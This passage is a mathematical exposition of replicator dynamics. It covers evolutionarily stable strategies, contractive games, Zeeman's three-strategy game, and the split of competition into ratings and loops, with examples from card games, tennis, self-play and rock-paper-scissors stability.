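with the sum over the strategies that the ESS uses. It equals a constant minus L, so it falls at exactly the rate at which L rises. It is zero when x = z and positive otherwise, and it becomes infinite if the population lacks a strategy that the ESS requires, in which case the population can't reach the ESS at all. Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, calls D the potential information of the population, by analogy with a statistician whose beliefs approach the true distribution. In the Hawk-Dove game it is −½ log(4h(1 − h)), which is the Lyapunov function h(1 − h) in another form. A population with 10% Hawks has D = 0.51, falling at a rate of 0.32.

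Taylor and Jonker gave the first proof that an ESS attracts, by a different method and with the extra assumption that strategies outside the ESS earn strictly less than the mean. Zeeman (1980), in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, removed that assumption. What one can't drop is continuous time. With separate generations the population can overshoot, and Taylor and Jonker describe a three-strategy game in which an ESS fails to attract for this reason. (Harper also states the result for separate generations, but the proof applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction.)

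### From nearby states to all of them

When the ESS contains every strategy, it attracts every path that starts with all strategies present, however far away. All strategies earn the same against such a z, so every x ties with z in the first ESS condition, and the advantage of z over the mean simplifies to

z'Ax − x'Ax = −(z − x)'A(z − x).

Doubling the distance from z along a straight line multiplies this by four, so its sign is the same all along the line. If it is positive close to z, it is positive all the way to the edge of the simplex, and D falls everywhere. The game then has no other Nash equilibrium, and therefore no other ESS, because at any other state x a player using z would earn more than the mean.

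The same argument works for a wider class of games. Let v be a shift in the shares, so that v_1 + … + v_n = 0. The shift changes payoffs by Av, and v'Av is the payoff change for the strategies that gain share minus the change for those that lose it, weighted by the size of each gain or loss. A game is contractive if v'Av ≤ 0 for every shift, which means that a growing mix of strategies never improves its payoff relative to the mix it replaces. *Stable Games and their Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2009) calls this property self-defeating externalities. The game is strictly contractive if v'Av < 0 for every nonzero shift, so that growth always lowers the relative payoff.

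Suppose z is a Nash equilibrium of a strictly contractive game. For any other state x,

z'Ax − x'Ax = (z − x)'Az − (z − x)'A(z − x).

The first term on the right cannot be negative, because no strategy earns more against z than z itself does. The second term subtracts a negative number, so the right side is positive and D falls everywhere. There is therefore only one Nash equilibrium, and every path that starts with all strategies present converges to it, even if some of those strategies die out on the way.

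Sandholm gives the war of attrition as an example. Two animals wait for a prize, and whoever waits longer gets it, but waiting reduces both animals' payoffs until the first one leaves. If they leave together, each gets half the prize on average. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and each animal can choose to leave immediately, after waiting has reduced its payoff by 1, or after waiting has reduced it by 2.

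| Payoff to | against leave at once | against leave at 1 | against leave at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave at 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Leave at 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 |

Here v'Av equals −(v_1² + v_3²), which is negative for every shift. All three strategies earn 0.3 when their shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, so every population that contains all three converges to that mixture. The game has no potential because it fails the test on triples.

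In a zero-sum game, v'Av is always zero, so the game is contractive but not strictly so. If it has an equilibrium with every strategy present, D stays constant and the population never gets closer to that equilibrium.

Hofbauer and Sandholm originally called contractive games stable. *Dissipativity Tools for Convergence to Nash Equilibria in Population Games* (2020) avoids that name because play in these games can still cycle under some updating rules. Convergence can fail even under close relatives of the replicator equation. In the replicator equation, a strategy's share depends on its accumulated payoff, and higher-order versions also process payoffs in other ways. *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (2026) proves that unless this processing satisfies a control-theory condition called passivity, some strictly contractive game has an equilibrium that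 is unstable under it.

### Zeeman's game

A state can attract nearby populations without being an ESS. Zeeman's example has three strategies.

| Payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Strategy 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Strategy 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 2, so all three strategies earn 2/3 when they are equally common, and the even mixture is a Nash equilibrium. Linearizing the replicator equation there gives the eigenvalues (−1 ± i√2)/3, which describe how small disturbances evolve. The real part is negative, so the even mixture is asymptotically stable. The imaginary part makes the population spiral around it about once every 13 units of time, and in one turn the disturbance shrinks to roughly 1% of its original size.

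The even mixture is not an ESS, because strategy 1 can invade it. Strategy 1 earns 2/3 against the even mixture, the same as the even mixture earns against itself, so the comparison depends on payoffs against strategy 1. Strategy 1 gets 0 against itself, which is more than the even mixture's (0 − 3 − 1)/3 = −4/3.

The population returns anyway because the extra individuals of strategy 1 lower strategy 2's payoff relative to strategy 3's, so strategy 3 spreads. Strategy 1 loses 4 whenever it meets strategy 3, which removes its advantage, and strategy 2 then recovers because it gains 5 against strategy 3. In a population that starts at 40%, 30% and 30%, strategy 1 climbs to about 43%, then falls as strategy 3 spreads, and the shares settle at one third each.

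A population playing only strategy 1 is at a strict equilibrium, and therefore an ESS, because strategy 1 earns 0 against itself while the others earn −3 and −1 against it. If strategy 1 is more than four times as common as strategy 3, it earns more than both of its rivals, so its ratio to strategy 3 keeps increasing and both rivals die out. For example, a population that starts with 50%, 40% and 10% playing strategies 1, 2 and 3 ends up with strategy 1 alone. Zeeman proves that every path with all three strategies present converges to the even mixture or to strategy 1, except for paths along a single dividing curve, which converge to a third Nash equilibrium at 80% strategy 1 and 20% strategy 3. The outcome therefore depends on the starting state, which could not happen if the even mixture were an ESS.

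Suppose instead that every individual inherits the even mixture and chooses among the three strategies at random. Strategy 1 can invade and take over, because it earns more than the randomisers as soon as it is present. The relative frequency of strategies 2 and 3 can't change to stop it, since every randomiser plays both equally often. This population initially behaves like one with a third of each type, but the outcome differs.

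Taylor and Jonker had found a similar game and explained it similarly. In their game, a group of two mutant types earns slightly more on average than the residents, but one type does much better than the other. The group could exploit its advantage only if the more successful type passed some of its payoff to the other, so that both grew together. They concluded that a stable state that isn't an ESS remains vulnerable to "concerted action on the part of a deviant subgroup". Hofbauer and Sigmund report Ross Cressman's exact version of this result. A state is an ESS if and only if the population's average behaviour returns to it whatever mixed strategies the individuals inherit, as long as some combination of those strategies can produce that state.

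Taylor and Jonker still expected biologists to keep using the ESS. It is easy to check and doesn't depend on a particular growth rule. It coincides with asymptotic stability in games with two strategies (apart from some degenerate cases) and in partnership games with any number of strategies.

### Strictly dominated strategies die out

A strategy i is strictly dominated if some other strategy, or some fixed mixture y of strategies, earns more than i in every state of the population. A player who cared only about payoffs would never use it. Selection removes it too, and the proof again combines logarithms:

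d/dt (log x_i − Σ y_j log x_j) = (Ax)_i − y'Ax.

The right-hand side is at most −c for some c > 0, so the share of i, divided by the weighted geometric mean of the shares in y, shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). That mean cannot exceed one, so the share of i goes to zero whatever the rest of the population does, even if it cycles.

A mixture can dominate strategy i even if no single strategy in it always beats i. Suppose a generalist earns 1 against every opponent, while each of two specialists earns 3 against its own type, 0 against the other specialist and 2 against the generalist. Each specialist does worse than the generalist when it faces the other specialist, but an even mixture of the two earns at least 1.5 against every opponent, so the generalist dies out.

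Once a strategy is nearly gone, another may become dominated among those that remain. It then earns less by a fixed margin, so it dies out too, and the same argument applies to each further strategy that becomes dominated. In the following game, strategy 3 always earns 1 less than strategy 2, and strategy 2 does better than strategy 1 only against strategy 3.

| Payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
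|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Strategy 3 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

If the population starts with 1% playing strategy 1, 9% playing strategy 2 and 90% playing strategy 3, strategy 2 spreads at the expense of strategy 3 and makes up 98% of the population after 7 units of time. This majority is temporary. The strategy 3 opponents that strategy 2 depended on have almost disappeared by then, and strategy 1, now at less than 1%, is growing. It reaches half the population after about 12 units and 99% after about 16.

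Elimination is guaranteed only for strictly dominated strategies. According to *Strictly Dominated Strategies in the Replicator-Mutator Dynamics*, a weakly dominated strategy, which sometimes ties with the better one, may survive because selection against it weakens near the edge of the simplex. Suppose strategies 1 and 2 each get 1 against themselves and each other. Against strategy 3, strategy 1 gets 1 and strategy 2 gets 0, while strategy 3 always gets 0. If all three start equally common, strategy 3 dies out so quickly that strategy 2 still makes up 39% of the population at the end.

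### Nash equilibrium without rational players

The usual argument for Nash equilibrium in classical game theory relies on strong assumptions about the players. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* lists perfect reasoning, shared prior beliefs and common knowledge of both as typical conditions. John Nash's 1950 thesis included a second interpretation, in which large populations of participants learn from experience which strategies do well and need not understand the game. The replicator equation makes this idea precise and assumes even less, since its participants only copy or reproduce.

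The case for Nash equilibrium is strongest in games that players could solve by repeatedly discarding dominated strategies. Rational players need to know more about one another's rationality for each round of discarding, while a population under selection needs only more time. Selection also reaches a Nash equilibrium from every fully mixed starting point in strictly contractive games, and Sandholm reports convergence for potential games too. These classes cover many applications, and none of the proofs requires players to be able to calculate.

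But they don't cover every game. Sandholm also describes games in which no reasonable updating rule leads to equilibrium from most starting states. For populations that keep cycling, Chakraborty, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Oscillatory evolutionarily stable state and limit cycle in replicator dynamics*, propose applying evolutionary stability to the cycle itself. Whether dominated strategies die out also depends on how people switch strategies. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) shows that dominated strategies can survive even when everyone imitates, if people choose whom to copy in a way that favours rare or common strategies.

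When a game has several equilibria, as the stag hunt and Zeeman's game do, the equilibrium conditions alone don't determine which one a population will reach. Maynard Smith acknowledged in 1982, in a passage that *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* quotes, that one then has to know the state of the ancestral population. Rational players face the same difficulty, since a hunter who knows that everyone is rational still doesn't know whether the others will hunt stag.

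Selection also acts only on the strategies that are present. A population can therefore settle at a state where an absent strategy would do better, unless mutation, experimentation or migration introduces that strategy.

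## Transitive and non-transitive competition

Constant fitness ranks the types in a population on a single scale. Whether a game's strategies can be ranked this way depends on how they fare against one another in pairs. This is easiest to see in a symmetric zero-sum game, where a_ij = −a_ji and the payoff a_ij is the margin by which strategy i beats strategy j. The mean payoff is then always zero, so a strategy's share grows whenever its average margin against the population is positive.

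### Rankings, ratings and loops

Competition is transitive if one can rank the strategies so that each beats all those below it. It is non-transitive if some strategies beat one another in a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. When there are no ties, a ranking exists exactly when no three strategies form a loop, as Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026) note in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*. Checking sets of three is enough because any longer loop includes three strategies that form a loop themselves. For example, suppose 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1. If 3 beats 1, then 1, 2 and 3 form a loop. If 1 beats 3, then 1, 3 and 4 form a loop.

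In additive competition, each strategy i has a rating s_i, and the margin by which i beats j is the difference between their ratings, a_ij = s_i − s_j. If strategy 1 beats strategy 2 by a margin of 2, and strategy 2 beats strategy 3 by the same margin, then strategy 1 must beat strategy 3 by exactly 4. A ranking would require only that strategy 1 beat strategy 3.

Transitivity and additivity are easy to confuse, partly because of terminology. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) calls a game transitive only if it is additive. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) distinguishes the two and shows that ratings can fail even when a clear ranking exists. Its example uses the Elo system from chess, in which the chance of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference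 in ratings. Suppose player 1 beats each of the other two players 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. If all pairs play equally often, the best-fitting Elo ratings rank the players by total wins. Player 2's 45% and 95% add up to more than player 1's 55% and 55%, so player 2 gets the higher rating, and the system wrongly predicts that player 2 will beat player 1.

In a population where fitness is the chance of winning, player 1's strategy would take over. It does better than player 3's against every opponent, and it also does better than player 2's once player 3's has almost disappeared.

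### Additive competition is selection with constant fitness

If margins are differences of ratings, the payoff to strategy i is

(Ax)_i = Σ (s_i − s_j) x_j = s_i − s̄,

where the sum runs over all opponents j and s̄ is the average rating in the population. Since the mean payoff is zero, the replicator equation becomes

dx_i/dt = x_i (s_i − s̄).

This is the equation for constant fitness, with ratings in place of fitness. Stronger opponents lower every strategy's payoff by the same amount, so the difference between any two strategies' payoffs never changes, and the strategy with the highest rating takes over. The contests of strength described earlier were of this kind.

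Among zero-sum games, the picture of a population climbing a fixed surface is exact only for additive competition, because no others have a potential. In a zero-sum game, the two sums in the test on triples are negatives of each other, so they are equal only if both are zero. The game therefore has a potential only if a_ij + a_jk = a_ik for all triples of strategies, which means that the margins add up. Hwang and Rey-Bellet express the same result in terms of payoffs: apart from column constants, a game is both zero-sum and potential exactly when each strategy earns a fixed amount whoever the opponent is.

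Games that follow the Elo model behave almost the same way. If fitness is the chance of winning, margins don't add up, because that chance is an S-shaped function of the rating difference. But a higher-rated strategy still does better than a lower-rated one against every opponent, so it strictly dominates the lower-rated strategy and always gains on it, at a speed that now depends on which other strategies are present.

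### Splitting a game into ratings and loops

Any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of an additive game and a cyclic one. To find the additive part, give each strategy a rating equal to its average margin against all n strategies, counting the zero against itself:

r_i = (a_i1 + a_i2 + … + a_in)/n.

The rest of each margin, c_ij = a_ij − (r_i − r_j), is the cyclic part. In this part, each row of c sums to zero, so every strategy's wins and losses cancel out. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the split also works with infinitely many strategies. They adapt it from the Hodge decomposition, which separates a flow on a network into a part that runs downhill and a part that circulates.

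Suppose strategy 1 beats strategy 2 by 2, strategy 2 beats strategy 3 by 2, and strategy 1 beats strategy 3 by 1. The average margins are (0 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1 for strategy 1, (−2 + 0 + 2)/3 = 0 for strategy 2 and (−1 − 2 + 0)/3 = −1 for strategy 3.

| Pair | Margin | Difference in ratings | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 against 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 against 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

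In the last column, 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each by 1. This is rock-paper-scissors, even though the full game has a clear ranking. We can find the strength of the loop without calculating the ratings, since ratings cancel around any loop: a_12 + a_23 + a_31 = 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, or 1 for each of the three pairs.

The ratings depend on which strategies are on the list. In rock-paper-scissors, all three ratings are zero. Balduzzi and colleagues add a second copy of scissors, which gives players no new options. Rock now beats two strategies and loses to one, so its rating rises to a quarter of a win, while paper's falls to minus a quarter.

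### Why a cyclic part need not cause cycling

In the three-strategy example, the payoff to strategy 1 is 2x_2 + x_3. This is positive whenever any other strategy is present, so the share of strategy 1 grows and approaches 100%. The same holds in any zero-sum game where one strategy beats all the others, even if the others beat one another in a cycle.

The loop affects the path but not the outcome. Suppose 1% of the population starts with strategy 1, 9% with strategy 2 and 90% with strategy 3. Strategy 2 does best at first because it beats the common strategy 3 by a wider margin than strategy 1 does. It reaches 68% of the population after about 2 units of time, then declines as strategy 1 spreads, and strategy 1 has nearly 90% after 4 units. With the ratings alone, strategy 2 would peak at only 32%, as the middle type did in the earlier example of constant fitness.

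With the same ratings and a leftover cyclic component of strength c, strategy 1 beats strategy 3 by 2 − c, so the three strategies beat one another in a cycle only if c exceeds 2.

Even a real loop may be temporary. If rock, paper and scissors beat one another by a margin of 1, and a fourth strategy beats each of them by 0.1, the fourth strategy's share y follows dy/dt = 0.1y(1 − y), regardless of the mix of the other three. It grows from 1% to 99% in 92 units of time. If the other three start out almost equally common, their relative shares cycle about four times before the fourth strategy almost completely replaces them.

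### Outside zero-sum games

Even when the two players' payoffs don't sum to zero, we can say that strategy i beats strategy j if i gets more than j when they meet (a_ij > a_ji). But selection also depends on how well a strategy does against itself, which this comparison leaves out. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 2 and the Dove gets 0, but Hawks don't take over because they do so badly against each other.

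A loop doesn't determine the outcome either. In Zeeman's game from the previous section, when strategy 1 meets strategy 2, strategy 1 gets 6 and strategy 2 loses 3. When strategy 2 meets strategy 3, strategy 2 gets 5 and strategy 3 gets 3. When strategy 3 meets strategy 1, strategy 3 loses 1 and strategy 1 loses 4. So the strategies beat one another in a loop, yet the population always settles down.

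Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that, apart from column constants, a general symmetric game has three parts: ratings, loops, and a partnership game in which the payoffs in each row and each column sum to zero. Zero-sum games lack the partnership part. Hawk-Dove has only the partnership part, since Hawks and Doves have the same average payoff in the table, and this is why they coexist.

In rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of w for a win and −l for a loss, the loop has strength (w + l)/2 and the partnership part has strength (w − l)/2. A game with wins of 2 and losses of 1 therefore has the same loop as a game with wins of 1 and losses of 2, but the partnership part draws the population toward the even mixture in the first game and pushes it away in the second.

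### Loops in a card game

Pokémon card players choose a deck before a tournament, and a deck that does well against one opponent may do badly against another. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (Ramos and Soria, 2026) reports win rates for the 14 most common decks at tournaments with at least 50 players between January 29 and February 19, 2026, which made up 69.5% of the field. Three of these decks form a loop: Dragapult won 64.1% of its matches against Charizard, Charizard won 55.8% against Gardevoir, and Gardevoir won 62.7% against Dragapult.

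Splitting the matchups into ratings and a loop shows how far these three decks are from a ranking. A tie counts as a third of a win, so the two win rates in a pairing add up to less than 100%, but half their difference gives a zero-sum margin. On this measure, the ratings span less than 5 percentage points, while the loop that remains has a strength of almost 13.

Other loops are weaker. Among the six most popular decks, 3 of the 20 possible triples form a loop, and two of these depend on margins of less than half a point. Mega Absol beats the other five, although its edge over Charizard is only 0.2 points. If these six were the only decks, Mega Absol would take over under the replicator equation. But Raging Bolt, a less common deck, wins 67.3% of its matches against Mega Absol, and no deck beats all 13 others.

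Ramos and Soria used the replicator equation to predict which decks would become more common. Dragapult was the most popular, with 15.5% of the field, but its expected win rate was only 46.7%, so they predicted its share would fall. Grimmsnarl had a 5.1% share and the highest expected win rate, 52.7%. They predicted that five decks would gain share and nine would lose it.

Ramos and Soria checked three of these predictions a day after the data ended. Mega Absol and Gardevoir were rising as predicted, but Grimmsnarl was falling. They attribute the error to the rise of Mega Absol, which wins 62.1% of its matches against Grimmsnarl. In additive competition, the payoff gap between two strategies is fixed, so such a reversal between them could not occur. When competition has loops, a prediction from current shares can soon be out of date. The check is very weak evidence for the model, because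 random guesses would get at least two of three directions right half the time.

The zero-sum version of the 14-deck game has a single symmetric equilibrium, a mixture of seven decks that excludes Dragapult. The exact mixture is uncertain because win rates for pairings with few matches have error margins of around 9 points. Ramos and Soria tested this uncertainty with the original win rates, starting from an equilibrium strategy that mixes six of the seven decks. When they varied the win rates within their error margins 10,000 times, the equilibrium had the same six decks in only 2.1% of cases, but it excluded Dragapult in 77.9%. Players may still choose Dragapult because they are familiar with it or own the cards, and such reasons would also slow the imitation that the replicator equation assumes.

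### Loops in tennis, and loops by chance

In tennis, Rafael Nadal won 24 of 40 matches against Roger Federer, Federer won 19 of 21 against Nikolay Davydenko, and Davydenko won 6 of 11 against Nadal. Clegg and Cartlidge (2025), in *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting*, attribute this cycle to playing styles. Nadal's high topspin troubled Federer's one-handed backhand, Davydenko's flat, early hitting gave Nadal less time to respond, and Federer's variety disrupted Davydenko's rhythm. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence that Davydenko had an advantage over Nadal is weak, because an evenly matched player would win at least 6 of 11 matches half the time.

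Chance alone produces many loops. If a coin flip decides every match, two of the eight sets of results among three players are loops, so a quarter of all triples loop on average. In a large field, a quarter is also about the highest proportion possible. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya also consider a model with a true ranking, in which the better player wins each match with probability p and the expected proportion of loops is p(1 − p). If the better player wins 85% of the time, almost 13% of triples loop on average, even though the underlying competition is transitive.

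The tennis figures are close to this. Clegg and Cartlidge collected about 20,000 matches each from the men's and women's tours between 2012 and 2025. For each of 12,052 test matches, they took opponents whom both players had already faced and checked whether the three had beaten one another in a loop. Loops made up 12.37% of triples among men and 13.87% among women. Two thirds of the pairs had met only once, so many of these loops may reflect a single lucky result.

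A better test is whether knowledge of loops helps to predict tennis matches. Clegg and Cartlidge trained a neural network on a graph of past results, which can represent loops, and compared it with Weighted Elo, a rating system that accounts for the number of games won. The network picked the winner in 65.7% of matches and Weighted Elo in 65.8%. A forecast that combined them was significantly more accurate than Weighted Elo alone, so the ratings omit some useful information. But the improvement was largest for players who had no opponents in common, where no such loop could be observed. Clegg and Cartlidge suggest that the improvement comes from how the network spreads information across all players, not from loops. The result supports using more than one number per player, but it is weak evidence that tennis is non-transitive.

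### Self-play and the disc game

Loops also matter for self-play, a method of training game-playing programs in which each new version learns to beat the one before. Self-play helped produce programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go. In additive competition, a program could train against any fixed opponent, because the program with the largest margin against one opponent also has the largest margin against all the others. Under the Elo model, a fixed opponent eventually becomes useless, because once a program wins almost every game, its results no longer show whether a change has improved it. Self-play solves this problem by supplying opponents of similar strength.

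Balduzzi and colleagues point out that the method assumes transitivity. It guarantees only that each version beats its predecessor, and treats this as progress against all earlier versions. They illustrate the failure with the disc game, in which each strategy is a point in a disc centred on the origin. The payoff to v = (v_1, v_2) against u = (u_1, u_2) is

v_1 u_2 − v_2 u_1.

If the two points are at distances R_v and R_u from the centre, this equals R_v R_u sin θ, where θ is the counterclockwise angle from v to u. So a point beats every opponent that lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from it. Three evenly spaced points on a circle around the centre form a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

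Suppose a program starts on the edge of the disc and each new version is the best reply to the last. The best reply is always on the edge, a quarter turn clockwise from the current version. The first new version beats the original by the largest possible margin. The second beats the first by the same margin but ties with the original, and the third loses to the original by the largest possible margin. The fourth is identical to the original, so the program has made no progress even though each version beat the one before it by as much as possible.

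Bertrand and colleagues show that the players in a disc game form one big loop if the centre lies inside the region they span, and have a ranking if it lies outside. The earlier example with margins of 2, 2 and 1 is a disc game with strategy 1 at (1, 0), strategy 2 at (2, 2) and strategy 3 at (0, 1). All three lie within a quarter turn, so one can rank them by angle. In *Principal Trade-off Analysis*, Strang, Sewell and colleagues (2022) interpret the two coordinates as traits that trade off against each other, and explain that every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies is a sum of disc games.

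To keep training from cycling, Balduzzi and colleagues keep a population of programs and train new ones against a mixture of them. In their preferred version, each program in the population's Nash equilibrium trains against those it already beats or ties with, which pushes the programs to become more different from one another. This version outperformed self-play and two other population methods on Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides 10 coins among three areas and tries to win the most areas, and on a similar continuous game. Some of the advantage over self-play came from keeping old programs. When they kept every program that self-play produced, self-play did slightly better at Blotto than the two other population methods.

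The same split into ratings and loops now appears in work on language models. Developers often train these models on human judgements about which of two answers is better. The usual method gives each answer a single score and uses the difference between two scores to calculate the chance that people prefer one answer to the other, so it can't represent a loop of preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a cyclic term, a sum of disc games, to the difference in scores.

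They keep the single score because disc games alone have trouble representing an answer that beats every answer in a loop. A single disc game can't do this, because the points of a loop surround the centre and no point can have all of them on its winning side. Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed number of disc games is enough for every possible loop. Using both terms improved the results of a model built on the small language model Gemma-2B-it by 1.23% on RewardBench 2, a test of how well such scoring models judge answers. This gain doesn't establish that human preferences often loop, because the extra term also makes the model more flexible in other ways.

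## Rock-paper-scissors: converging, circling and spiralling outward

When three strategies beat one another in a loop, the population may settle down, repeat the same cycle forever, or swing more and more widely. In rock-paper-scissors, the outcome depends on how the payoff gained from a win compares in size with the payoff lost in a defeat.

| Payoff to | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
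|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −l | w |
| Paper | w | 0 | −l |
| Scissors | −l | w | 0 |

A win has payoff w, a loss has payoff −l and a tie has payoff 0, where w and l are both positive. Let x_1, x_2 and x_3 be the population shares of rock, paper and scissors. All three strategies have the same payoff when each has a third of the population, and this even mix is the only Nash equilibrium.

### The product of the shares

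The product x_1 x_2 x_3 is largest at the even mix, where it equals 1/27, and falls to zero at the edge of the simplex, where some strategy is missing. It therefore measures how close the population is to losing a strategy. The logarithm of each share changes at a rate equal to that strategy's payoff minus the mean payoff, so the logarithm of the product changes at a rate equal to the sum of the three payoffs minus three times the mean payoff.

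Each share appears in the three payoffs once with w and once with −l, so the payoffs add up to w − l. For the mean, let

s = x_1 x_2 + x_2 x_3 + x_3 x_1.

Two randomly chosen players use different strategies with probability 2s, and then they average (w − l)/2 each. The mean payoff is therefore (w − l)s, and

d log(x_1 x_2 x_3)/dt = (w − l)(1 − 3s).

The second factor is never negative, because

1 − 3s = ½[(x_1 − x_2)² + (x_2 − x_3)² + (x_3 − x_1)²],

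which is zero only at the even mix. Everywhere else, the sign of w − l decides whether the product rises or falls.

If w exceeds l, the product is a Lyapunov function that rises until the shares are equal, so every population that contains all three strategies converges to the even mix. If w equals l, the product never changes. The states with a given product form a ring around the even mix, and the population circles its ring forever. If l exceeds w, the product falls toward zero and the population spirals out to the edge, unless it starts exactly at the even mix. When l exceeds w, the mean payoff is also lowest at the Nash equilibrium, because s is largest there and w − l is negative.

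### Three paths from one starting point

Suppose 60% of the population plays rock and 20% each play paper and scissors.

With w = 2 and l = 1, paper spreads first because it beats rock, the most common strategy at the start. Paper peaks at 52% after 2.4 units of time, scissors at just over 45% after 4.9 units, and rock at about 41% after 7.3. After 20 units, all three shares are within about one percentage point of a third.

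With w = l = 1, the product of the three shares stays at 0.024. Paper reaches 60% after 4 units of time and scissors after 8, and the population is back where it started after 12. Each share falls to a low of 12.6% once per cycle, when the other two strategies have 43.7% each.

With w = 1 and l = 2, paper peaks at 72% and scissors at 85%. The table starts when paper overtakes rock, after 1.4 time units. For each strategy in turn, it shows how long that strategy is the most common and how rare another strategy becomes around the time the lead changes.

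| Most common strategy | Time in the lead | Rarest strategy around the next change | Its lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 3.0 | Rock | 3.8% |
| Scissors | 3.7 | Paper | 0.7% |
| Rock | 5.3 | Scissors | 0.03% |
| Paper | 8.5 | Rock | 5 in 10 million |
| Scissors | 15 | Paper | 1 in a trillion |

Close to the even mix, one turn takes about 21.8/(w + l) units of time and multiplies the distance from the even mix by about

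exp(−3.63 (w − l)/(w + l)).

For w = 2 and l = 1 this factor is 0.30, and for w = 1 and l = 2 it is 3.4. If l is just 1% larger than w, the factor is about 1.02, so it is hard to tell a slow outward spiral from a closed ring over a few turns.

### When the wins and losses differ

In most real loops, the three wins differ from one another, and so do the three losses. Let w_R be what rock gains from scissors and l_R what it loses to paper, and define the payoffs of paper and scissors in the same way. If ties still pay zero, the determinant of the payoff matrix is

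det A = w_R w_P w_S − l_R l_P l_S.

Zeeman proved that the sign of the payoff matrix's determinant decides the outcome. There is always exactly one rest point with all three strategies present. If the determinant is positive, every path that starts with all three strategies converges to that point. If it is zero, the paths circle around the point, and if it is negative, they spiral away from it to the edge. (If ties don't pay zero, one first subtracts a constant from each column to make the diagonal zero.) Hofbauer and Sigmund show that, equivalently, the rest point attracts exactly when the mean payoff there is positive.

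The determinant compares the product of the wins with the product of the losses, so one large win can make up for two small ones. Suppose each strategy loses 1.5 in a defeat, while rock gains 4 from a win and paper and scissors gain only 1. The wins multiply to 4 and the losses to about 3.4, so the population converges, even though paper and scissors lose more in a defeat than they gain from a win. It settles at 31.3% rock, 49.5% paper and 19.2% scissors. Rock's large win over scissors benefits paper most, because it keeps scissors rare and scissors beats paper.

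Zeeman used the theorem to correct a mistake by Taylor and Jonker. They had given an example, suggested by computer calculations, in which the equilibrium becomes unstable as one payoff passes a threshold, and concluded that a small attracting cycle then appears around it, which would make the population oscillate gently. Subtracting a suitable constant from each column turns the game into rock-paper-scissors. At the threshold, its determinant is zero and all the paths are closed. Just beyond it, they all spiral out to the edge, so a tiny change in one payoff can turn a stable mixture into swings that eventually bring each strategy in turn close to extinction.

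*How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2026) applies the same condition to politics. In this model, people who defend democratic institutions beat those who disrupt them. But defenders lose to people who neither punish disruption nor approve of confronting it, and who therefore avoid the burden of defence. Disruptors then spread among people who don't punish them. If the product of the losses exceeds the product of the wins, disruption keeps returning and lasts longer each time. Topaz points out that no study has measured the growth rates the condition requires, so the model shows how such a cycle could arise but is not evidence that any country is in one.

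### The heteroclinic cycle

When l exceeds w, the population approaches the boundary of the triangle but does not converge to a single state. On the edge between rock and paper, scissors is missing, so paper replaces rock. On the next edge scissors replaces paper, and on the last one rock replaces scissors. The three corners and the edges that join them form a heteroclinic cycle, a loop of unstable rest points connected by paths.

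The growth rates near each corner determine how the population moves around this loop. When almost everyone plays rock, the mean payoff is close to zero. A rare paper player gets w from nearly every opponent, so paper's share grows at rate w. A rare scissors player loses l to nearly every opponent, so scissors' share shrinks at rate l. The same two rates apply at the other corners, with the strategies in different roles.

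Suppose the population stays near the rock corner for a time T.

1. Scissors has just lost its majority to rock. During the stay, its share shrinks by a factor of about e^(−lT).
2. Paper is very rare at first but grows at rate w. The stay ends when paper becomes common and replaces rock.
3. The population is now near the paper corner, where scissors has the advantage and grows at rate w. It first has to make up for its earlier decline, which takes a time of about lT/w.
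4. Meanwhile rock shrinks at rate l for this longer time, so it becomes even rarer than scissors was, and the stay at the scissors corner will be longer still.

Each stay therefore lasts about l/w times as long as the one before. In the table above, l/w is 2, but the first leads grow by a smaller factor because the population is not yet close to the corners. The ratio of the last two leads is about 1.75, and later ratios approach 2.

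With unequal payoffs, the ratio differs from stay to stay. Topaz reports that it depends on how fast the rarest strategy shrank at the last corner compared with how fast it grows at the next. Some stays may be shorter than the one before, but a full turn multiplies the length of every stay by l_R l_P l_S/(w_R w_P w_S). This factor is greater than one exactly when Zeeman's determinant is negative.

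Sigmund compares the motion to punctuated equilibrium, the idea that evolution alternates between long periods of little change and short bursts of rapid change. Near a corner, the population seems to be at rest, but the strategy that will replace the majority is growing exponentially while still too rare to notice.

*Nonlinear Aspects of Competition between Three Species* (May and Leonard, 1975) reports this behaviour in a model of three competing species. The swings are bounded in size because a share can't exceed 100%, but each cycle takes longer than the last.

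### Why the model fails on the outward spiral

The lowest shares fall much faster than the stays lengthen. If T grows by a factor of l/w, so does the exponent in e^(−lT). With l/w = 2, each low is a little over five times the square of the one before, so the table goes from 0.7% to 1 in a trillion in three steps. In a population of a billion, 5 in 10 million is 500 individuals, while 1 in a trillion is a thousandth of one individual. The path reaches the 1-in-a-trillion low after about 37 units of time. The next low is about 1 in 10²³.

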